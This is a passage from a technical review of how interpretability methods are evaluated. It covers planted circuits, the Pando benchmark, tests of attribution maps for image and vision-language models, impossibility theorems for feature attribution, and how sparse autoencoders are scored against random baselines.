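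Testing methods on planted mechanisms is useful only if they perform similarly on naturally trained models. Gupta and colleagues give some evidence that they do. The weights of their transformers have a similar distribution to those of ordinary transformers, and removing the parts that ACDC rejects affects accuracy in a similar way. They call their benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on these small models won't give faithful results on large ones.

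Results from Mueller and colleagues cast doubt on this argument. They tested several methods on a planted circuit for naming the recipient, and on GPT-2 performing the same task:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance from full faithfulness, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast gradient estimate, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
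| Integrated gradients, on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching did worse than guessing on the planted circuit but was the best method on GPT-2. The fast estimate with average activations beat one form of integrated gradients on the planted circuit but did far worse than it on GPT-2.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored worse because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. The comparison also includes only one planted circuit. The GPT-2 scores are a proxy, computed by replacing components with activations from another prompt, so they favour methods that search for circuits using the same kind of replacement.

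Planting a circuit can also make a model differ from ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their transformers have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models matched the programs perfectly. This may have made some gradient-based methods perform worse than they would on ordinary models, so we should be cautious about ruling out a method because it fails on a planted circuit.

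### Can an explanation predict new behaviour?

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do with inputs they haven't tried. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts short rules from text classifiers. Across six yes-or-no tasks, single-variable rules reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions, and 16-variable rules reproduced 88.8%.

Such figures need a baseline, because people can often predict a model's answers from its past answers or from the reasons it gives when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate what interpretability tools add from what anyone could learn in these ways.

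Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a random decision tree. Each tree uses one to four of ten fields to reach a yes-or-no decision. In one scenario, the fields include a car's brand, price and condition. Other scenarios involve choosing a film and detecting policy violations. The researchers kept only the models that followed their tree with more than 95% accuracy.

A third of the models learned only to give the decision. Another third also learned to explain it truthfully, and the rest learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields.

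An AI agent then receives ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in accuracy should come from the tool. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

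Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output $W$ provides about a new decision $Y$, beyond what the observed decisions $D$, any explanation $V$ from the model and the new input $X$ already provide. If a tool provides 0.02 nats of information, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the examples already reveal can't raise it at all.

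The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The columns show what kind of explanation the models had learned to give, but only the second row uses those explanations.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
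| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a vote among decision trees replaces the AI agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the best tool was RelP (relevance patching), which uses a modified gradient calculation to score each field. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

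RelP's lead over the baseline is modest. For models without explanations, it scored 80.6% on cars (baseline 74.4%), 77.0% on films (73.6%) and 81.4% on policy violations (76.8%). The 90% confidence intervals, about four points on either side, overlap in all three scenarios. When the scenarios are combined, the intervals are 0.3 points apart (77.6 to 81.8 for RelP and 72.7 to 77.3 for the baseline).

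The methods may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. Both used the same models and the same ten examples, so an interval for the difference between them within each model would be more informative.

The method in the last row is a more serious challenge. It generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote, without access to the model's internals. It nearly matches RelP when explanations are misleading. Assuming that the rule is a tree gives it an advantage, but its success suggests that some of RelP's benefit could come from better reasoning about the examples.

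RelP is more clearly useful for finding which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the inferred rule includes most of the relevant fields and few others. RelP scored 78.4%, the tree vote 68.0% and the baseline 61.6%. Much of this advantage disappears when the agent predicts decisions, because it also has to find the right thresholds, such as the price above which the answer changes. With four-field trees, every AI agent predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

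The other tools mostly show what is in the input. When the car is a BMW, SAE features for car brands are active whether or not the brand affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's field scores depended on whether the field was in the rule. The share was 56% for RelP and 19% for plain gradients, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and SAEs.

An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method and gained only one or two points over RelP.

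Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. That seems plausible, but the setting also differs from harder ones in ways that could hurt particular tools. The SAEs and transcoders came from Gemma Scope, which was made for the original model, not the fine-tuned copies. The circuit traces were so long that they had to be filtered and cut. Researchers can see from the trees which fields affect each decision, but not how the network computes it.

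The models in *Pando* also process only text, where each field has its own words, and RelP adds up the scores of those words. The colour of a car in a photograph has no such words, and information about it may have spread to visual tokens elsewhere in the image. Researchers could fine-tune a vision-language model to follow a tree based on visual attributes to test whether RelP keeps its lead.

### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

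The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes judging interpretability by ordinary scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses identify the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds for unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it specifies in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

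Suppose a neuron in a translation model is active for male doctors. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the labels "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Only "doctor" suggests that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a male nurse could help decide between the two labels.

Their conclusions cover four families of methods. The only family not yet described is concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts that experts labelled in advance.

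| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards, but these are broad judgments without a scoring procedure, and a careful study could make falsifiable predictions using any of the four. Circuits and activation patching have no separate row, although Lee and colleagues think that causal methods more often produce testable hypotheses. Attention does worst, which is a concern for the Gemma 3 circuits because Yang and colleagues used attention maps to interpret the visual features.

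## How are maps of important pixels and words tested, and do the tests work?

An attribution map is a narrower claim about a model than a circuit is, and researchers can test it directly by removing the parts of the input it ranks highest and seeing how the output changes. They developed most of the standard tests for image classifiers between 2016 and 2023, and now apply them, with some changes, to models that write text.

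### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, researchers divide a picture into regions and remove them one at a time, starting with the region the map ranks highest. After each removal, they record the model's probability for its original answer. With a faithful map, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the regions in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The usual summary is the average height of the curve:

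$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f(x_s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions and $f(x_s)$ is the probability after removing (or restoring) $s$ of them. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion.

A network needs a number for every pixel, so researchers have to fill the holes they make in an image, and what they fill them with can decide which map scores better. Suppose a model recognises a dog in the snow with a probability of 0.9. Map A ranks the regions as head, body, ball, snow, sky. Map B ranks them as snow, head, body, ball, sky. The table shows invented probabilities for three ways of filling the holes.

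| Fill-in | Map | Intact | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | 5 gone | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Black | B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.30** |
| Blur | A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.48** |
| Blur | B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Inpainting | A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.30** |
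| Inpainting | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

When the removed pixels are filled with black, map B scores better. A large black area is unlike anything in the training data, so the model loses confidence even though the snow it covers gave little evidence of the dog. Inpainting uses another model to fill the hole with plausible content, such as grass. The dog then stays obvious until its head is removed, so map A scores better. Blurring leaves colours and rough shapes, so it hides less and the two maps score almost the same.

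*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) found such reversals in real classifiers. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, ranked first of three methods when removed pixels were filled in from random training images, and last when a diffusion model filled them in.

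They then tried 40 set-ups on 100 photographs, varying the fill-in, the number of regions and the classifier. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when they removed the most important regions first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. Anyone promoting a new method could therefore pick a set-up in which it ranks first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats such selection as an attack on the evaluation and shows that innocent-looking changes in settings can greatly alter the results.

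A score can fall both because the model has lost information and because what remains looks unnatural, according to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022). How unnatural a picture looks also depends on the model. Blücher and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same architecture and found that one still recognised pictures largely covered in plain patches, because it had learned to ignore such patches in training.

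To fix this, they run the test in both directions and subtract the score for removing the most important regions first from the score for removing the least important first. A fill-in that confuses the model lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. With this change, the 40 set-ups produced only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. This agreement makes it harder to pick a set-up that gives a convenient ranking, though it doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

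### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues had proposed a more radical solution in 2019, remove and retrain (ROAR). They deleted the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new classifier on the damaged images and measured the loss in accuracy:

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{retrained without the top } t\%}$$

The new classifier is trained on images with such damage, so the fill-in is no longer unlike its training data. But it is a different classifier from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original recognises dogs by their heads and ignores their paws. A faithful map highlights the heads, but once they are removed, the retrained classifier may learn to use the paws and lose hardly any accuracy. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole still suggests a dog.

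Comparing seven methods at five levels of removal would take 35 training runs, which is infeasible for a large generative model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* warns that evaluations based on changing pixels can require an impractical amount of computation even for image classifiers. Later work has mostly focused on better ways to fill in what was removed instead. *IBO* (2024), for example, uses a diffusion model to fill the gaps in images of tissue samples.

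### Comparing a map with a known answer

Researchers can also compare maps with regions that people have marked. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the marked region. Overlap scores such as intersection over union (IoU) measure how closely the map matches the whole region.

These tests reward plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and fail. Synthetic scenes avoid some of this. In CLEVR-XAI, which Arras and colleagues published in 2022, a program generates pictures of simple coloured objects along with questions about them, so it also determines which objects someone needs to see to answer. One of the scores is the share of the map's positive relevance $R_p$ that falls on those objects:

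$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{relevant objects}} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

A model could still reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) come closer to measuring what the model uses. They generate artificial birds and remove one body part at a time. The change in the output shows how much each part matters to that model, and they can compare the map with this result. Because the birds are synthetic, removing a beak doesn't leave a black hole in the picture.

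Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, applied a similar idea to real images and generative models. They took X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked six models, including Gemma 3 4B, whether each finding was present. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the editor changed the rest of the picture. This left 1,880 cases with direct answers and 2,060 in which the models reasoned step by step.

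None of the 11 existing attribution methods tested found the boxes reliably. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap with the boxes on two of the three sources of X-rays, at 39.2% and 22.7%. Its maps covered at least 99.9% of the boxes' area, but their precision was no higher than their overlap, which means they marked almost the whole X-ray.

The scores also depended on how Xiong and colleagues converted the maps to boxes. With one fixed threshold, occlusion, which hides parts of the picture in turn, scored 20.4% and integrated gradients scored 13.2%. After they tuned the threshold for each method and model, integrated gradients was slightly ahead, at 26.4% to 25.8%.

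The paper's own method, MedFocus, blacks out anatomical regions one by one and picks the region or group with the largest effect on the answer. It reached 37.9%, but it chooses from a list of body parts supplied by one of the three X-ray sources, which should help it match boxes that experts drew around anatomy. It did worse with inpainting (32.3%) than with black boxes, so a more natural fill-in doesn't always give a better explanation.

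The filter makes these boxes much better evidence than ordinary human annotations. It shows that the model needed something in the box, but not that it used the whole box, so a map that found exactly the right spot could still overlap little with the box. Few cases pass the filter, either: Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was both correct and dependent on the box for only 2.3% of the questions with direct answers.

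### Scrambling the weights

A faithful map has to depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a sanity check in 2018. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving down layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. They then measured how similar the new map was to the original, for example by rank correlation:

$$\rho\bigl(\phi(f_{\text{trained}}, x),\ \phi(f_{\text{randomised}}, x)\bigr)$$

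where $\phi$ is the map and $x$ the picture. A value near 1 is a bad sign. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly changed when the higher layers were random. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the picture whether or not the network knows anything about it.

Passing this check doesn't make a map faithful, since random noise would pass too. A slow change in the map can also be harmless if the method draws on early layers, which are randomised last. In a vision-language model, we could learn more by randomising only the language model. If the map for the word "dog" still highlighted the dog, it would reflect what is prominent in the image encoder's output, not how the model produced the word.

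### Testing the tests

Attribution methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. The metrics meant to resolve these contradictions also give conflicting results. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus to test the metrics. It checks that a metric's scores stay about the same when changes to the input or the weights are too small to matter, and that they change when the model is disrupted. These tests can expose an erratic metric, but they can't show that a metric that passes measures faithfulness.

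Methods and metrics built for ordinary photographs may also not suit other kinds of images. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) therefore examined ten metrics on remote sensing images.

Multimodal models have the same problem. Qin and colleagues compared LEMON, their fast perturbation method, with DIME and MM-SHAP by deleting image regions and question words in order of importance. Their score is the area *above* the deletion curve, so higher is better. For LXMERT, DIME scored 1.41, LEMON 1.37 and MM-SHAP 0.99, but MM-SHAP gave the most repeatable rankings. For CLIP, DIME scored 1.28 and LEMON 1.10, but the standard deviation across examples was more than 2.8 for both.

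They also compared LEMON's maps with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, but for only 24 predictions from a classifier. LEMON's top eight regions typically covered 97% of the marked area, but only 41% of their weight fell inside it. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, they didn't check whether the classifier depended on those areas.

### When the model writes a sentence

Each token in a caption can have its own map. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves". The map for "cat" should show the cat, but the model can easily guess "bananas" from the earlier words.

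This complicates the deletion test. If the model wrote a new caption after every deletion, researchers would have no common text to compare. They therefore feed it the original text and measure how probable each token remains. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, average over the tokens as follows:

$$f(x') = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

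where $x'$ is the damaged input, $y_t$ is a token of the original response and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The drawback is that the original text is full of hints. Even with the cat gone, "A cat is perched on a" still makes a tree likely.

Language priors, meaning what a model predicts from text alone, can hide most of the difference between good and bad maps. Chen and colleagues tested three methods on visual questions with LLaVA-1.5, and the deletion scores for whole answers ranged only from 0.747 to 0.775. When they counted only the tokens whose scores changed by more than 0.2 after the entire picture was masked, the range widened to 0.503–0.604.

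*Saliency-R1* (2026) deals with the same problem by measuring every result against a blank image. With $L$ for the average log-probability of the response, this amounts to

$$\frac{L(x') - L(\text{blank})}{L(x) - L(\text{blank})}$$

which is 1 for the intact picture and 0 for the blank one. The ratio becomes unstable when the model barely needs the picture, because the denominator is then close to zero. In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,000 captioned photographs, the method in *Saliency-R1* beat the next best by 5.5% after deletion of 5% of the pixels, but by only 2.6% after deletion of 30%.

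Small deletions are probably a fairer test than large ones. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) argues for them because they measure the effect of the top-ranked regions before the effects of large masks and unnatural pictures dominate. It also holds the preceding text constant and scores single object words, which avoids averaging over words the picture hardly affects.

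Comparing the full picture with a blank one can miss a word's dependence on the image. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 without the picture, 0.9 when half the regions are visible and 0.5 again when the rest appear. The difference between the first and last probabilities is zero, although the picture affects the word. Chen and colleagues therefore restore the regions in order of importance and add up how far the probability rises above its lowest point along the way.

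### Studying for the exam

Chen and colleagues' method, EAGLE, divides the picture into 64 regions and searches for the best order in which to add them. At each step it chooses the region that maximises

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = p(\text{answer} \mid S) + 1 - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{everything except } S)$$

for a single target token, where $S$ is the set of regions chosen so far. The first term is high when the chosen regions are enough to produce the answer, which is what insertion measures. The rest is high when the model can't produce the answer without them, which is what deletion measures. EAGLE therefore optimises almost exactly the quantities that its evaluation reports.

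On captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues' method beat the best competitors on both tests. It scored 0.70 against 0.56 on insertion, and 0.46 against 0.51 on deletion, where lower is better. When they dropped the deletion part of the formula, the deletion score worsened to 0.53 and the insertion score hardly changed. Dropping the insertion part lowered the insertion score to 0.62 and left the deletion score almost unchanged.

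Optimising deletion and insertion directly is arguably reasonable if they define faithfulness, but the method's scores then can't be used to check whether the definition is good. Any quirk of the fill-in will also affect both the map and its score. Blücher and colleagues found that perturbation methods score best when they use the same fill-in as the test, although in their experiments even a version with a different fill-in beat the other kinds of method. The pointing game is more independent evidence for EAGLE, because EAGLE's search doesn't optimise it. For single words in captions from the same model, the brightest point on EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the best competitor.

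To reach this quality, EAGLE runs the model thousands of times. It took about seven minutes per caption, while its competitors took one minute or less.

### Evidence that travels through the text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a picture can influence the answer through the words it writes along the way. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, an officer's cap affected the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

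Their method, VTRACE, estimates the direct influence between every pair of tokens from what the attention layers copy, and collects the results in a matrix $W$. It then sums over paths of every length:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a path is the product of its links, as in attention rollout, but $\gamma$ also scales each link. The sum is finite because each token can influence only later tokens.

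Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE against seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked image patches and words together. On average, VTRACE improved on the best existing results by 7.1% for insertion and 18.0% for deletion. Removing the indirect paths lowered its insertion score from 0.61 to 0.47, so those paths account for much of its success. VTRACE also did well when the model's answer was wrong. Xiong and colleagues had to exclude such cases because an expert's box can't show what caused a model's error.

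Ranking image patches and words together raises the question of how much credit each should get. When Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs, two of the existing methods ranked no image patches in their top ten, which included answer letters and punctuation, while VTRACE ranked seven. VTRACE's ranking looks more sensible, but the number of patches in the top ten only measures plausibility, because a model may really depend heavily on the answer letters. The apparent balance between words and images also depended heavily on the method in Qin and colleagues' results. For CLIP, SHAP's deletion score was 4.12 for words and 0.14 for image regions, while LIME's were 2.80 and 2.05.

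VTRACE sets the balance by masking the picture, the text or both, and measuring the drop $D$ in the response's log-probability. It gives the picture

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\bigr)$$

and the text the rest of $D_{\text{both}}$. This is a Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly. It can't show whether the picture and the text work together. Suppose the question is "What colour is the car?" and masking either the picture or the question costs the full 4 points, as does masking both. Each gets 2. If the picture and the text instead contributed 2 points each, independently, each would also get 2. The difference appears only in $D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{both}}$, which is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

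LEMON's linear model has the same blind spot, because it gives every region and word a separate weight.

### Which words of an instruction changed a picture

For models that produce images, researchers often want a map of the prompt. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts a method called SMILE to language models and to two image editors, Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo. The adapted version, gSMILE, creates variations of an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing" and runs the editor on each. It measures how far the output shifts from the original with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Finally, it fits a linear model:

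$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta}\ \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\Delta_j - \theta_0 - \theta^{\top} z_j\bigr)^2$$

where $z_j$ encodes the words in variation $j$, $\Delta_j$ is the shift in the output, and $w_j$ gives more weight to variations close to the original. The coefficients $\theta$ are the importance scores of the words.

This works without access to the model's internals and doesn't require choosing what to put in place of missing pixels. But a single number for how much the whole picture changed can't show where "snowing" took effect, or whether another word altered something else.

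Dehghani evaluates the scores in several ways. Accuracy compares them with reference scores for the words. If people choose those references by what ought to matter, accuracy will reward plausible answers. Fidelity is closer to a measure of faithfulness, since it measures how well the linear model reproduces the measured shifts. Even a good fit applies only to instructions similar to those used to fit the linear model.

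### What some maps can't tell anyone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether people can use a map to predict how a model would react to a change in the input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

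$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

When there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its score, so the score can be the same in two models that respond to a small change in opposite ways. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a region, now at 0.8, with a baseline of 0. In model A, the output always equals the brightness. In model B, the output rises to 1 at a brightness of 0.6 and then falls, passing through 0.8 at the current brightness. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.8 now, so the score must be 0.8 in both models. Yet making the region slightly brighter raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

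The general theorem says that someone who sees only the scores can't reliably tell two such behaviours apart:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

For example, a test that correctly flags 90% of the models with one behaviour may also wrongly flag at least 90% of those with the other, which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that features can vary continuously around the current input and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and be piecewise linear (made of straight segments) elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The proof then changes the model far from the input until the score reaches the desired value.

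This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels in small classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about large regions or generative models.

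The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't both complete and linear, such as EAGLE or plain gradients. If the change to the input is small enough, gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to it, while SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to words that are either present or absent, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. It leaves open whether knowledge of how a model was trained could make the scores informative.

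Bilodeau and colleagues suggest starting from the question someone wants answered and running the model on changed inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful influence from ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. That is a lot of runs for a large vision-language model, but a narrower question, such as whether removing one watermark changes one answer, takes only two.

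## How are learned feature dictionaries scored, and do the scores agree?

Unlike an attribution map, which describes one output, a feature dictionary is supposed to describe everything a layer can represent, so researchers have to judge thousands of features at once. They usually start with the two quantities that training already optimises, reconstruction error and the number of active features. Neither measures whether a feature stands for a concept that people would recognise. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for each activation. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

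### The scores in use

The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance, also written $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

An explained variance of 0.85 means that the remaining error is 15% of the variance in the activations. A related score measures how much worse the model predicts when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the original activations. Suppose a language model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 when zeros replace the activations and 2.4 with the reconstruction. Zeros raise the loss by 8.0, and the SAE recovers 7.6 of that, or 95%. Sparsity is either the number of features active on an input, known as $L_0$, or that number as a share of the dictionary.

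The monosemanticity score tests whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it for feature $k$ and $n$ pictures as

$$\mathrm{MS}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} a_i^{(k)}\, a_l^{(k)}\, S_{il}$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the feature's activation on picture $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of two pictures according to a separate image encoder.

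In this form the score has a serious flaw, because it divides by the number of all pairs. Suppose a feature is fully active on ten identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. It scores 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A feature that is fully active on all 1,000 gets the average similarity of the whole collection, which might be 0.1. So a feature that perfectly detects something rare scores about a thousand times lower than one that detects nothing. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs instead would give the rare feature a score of 1.

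The automated interpretability score measures how well an AI model can predict a feature's activations from its own description of the feature. Some researchers, including Cunningham and colleagues, report a correlation, while others report the share of examples that the model classifies correctly. Other scores compare features with human labels for the data.

### What SAEBench found in text models

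Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, and gave each eight scores. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better results on the other scores. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that a small set of general features has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than that of the best designs, but it ranked first on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity.

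Larger dictionaries (65,000 features instead of 4,000) improved reconstruction and the automated score in every design, but in most designs they made it harder to isolate a concept. One test of isolation starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switch off the 20 features most related to gender and check whether the classifier improves. Only Matryoshka SAEs generally did better on this test as they grew.

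A likely reason is that sparsity favours overly specialised features. Separate "pig" and "mammal" features would both be active on a pig, while a "pig" feature that includes being a mammal can represent it alone. The "mammal" feature then learns not to activate on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption and describe a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. A person reading only the examples that activate the feature most strongly would not notice these misses.

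The different scores also favoured different levels of sparsity, and Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining them into one number.

### Scores for random networks and random dictionaries

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, and the same test can be applied to feature dictionaries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia text models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers.

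A random network still gives the word "Monday" a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for "Monday" that is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance. A random image encoder would presumably also preserve some colours and edges, which an SAE could pick up.

The same results show that features from trained and random networks do differ, although the average automated score often doesn't reflect this. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while most features from random networks were active on only one or a few. The gap in automated scores was also larger in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that these scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

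Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the text model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the features' directions are random and fixed. In another, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder is random, so chance largely determines what activates each feature. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active at a time:

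| SAE | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on detection. In the editing test, the researchers move feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

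Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs.

The version with the best results is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and this leaves plenty of room to learn a concept. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, but detection fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so the researchers' criticism still holds in a weaker form.

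The automated score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The SAE with restricted directions had a normally trained encoder, so it is unsurprising that it scored 0.88, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Half of the editing score rewards leaving other facts unchanged, so a method could get about 0.5 by changing nothing. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts at chance level, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

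Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores and not of SAEs in general. Their only test on images compared trained and random SAEs for CLIP by eye. Trained features looked clearer in two of the four layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two.
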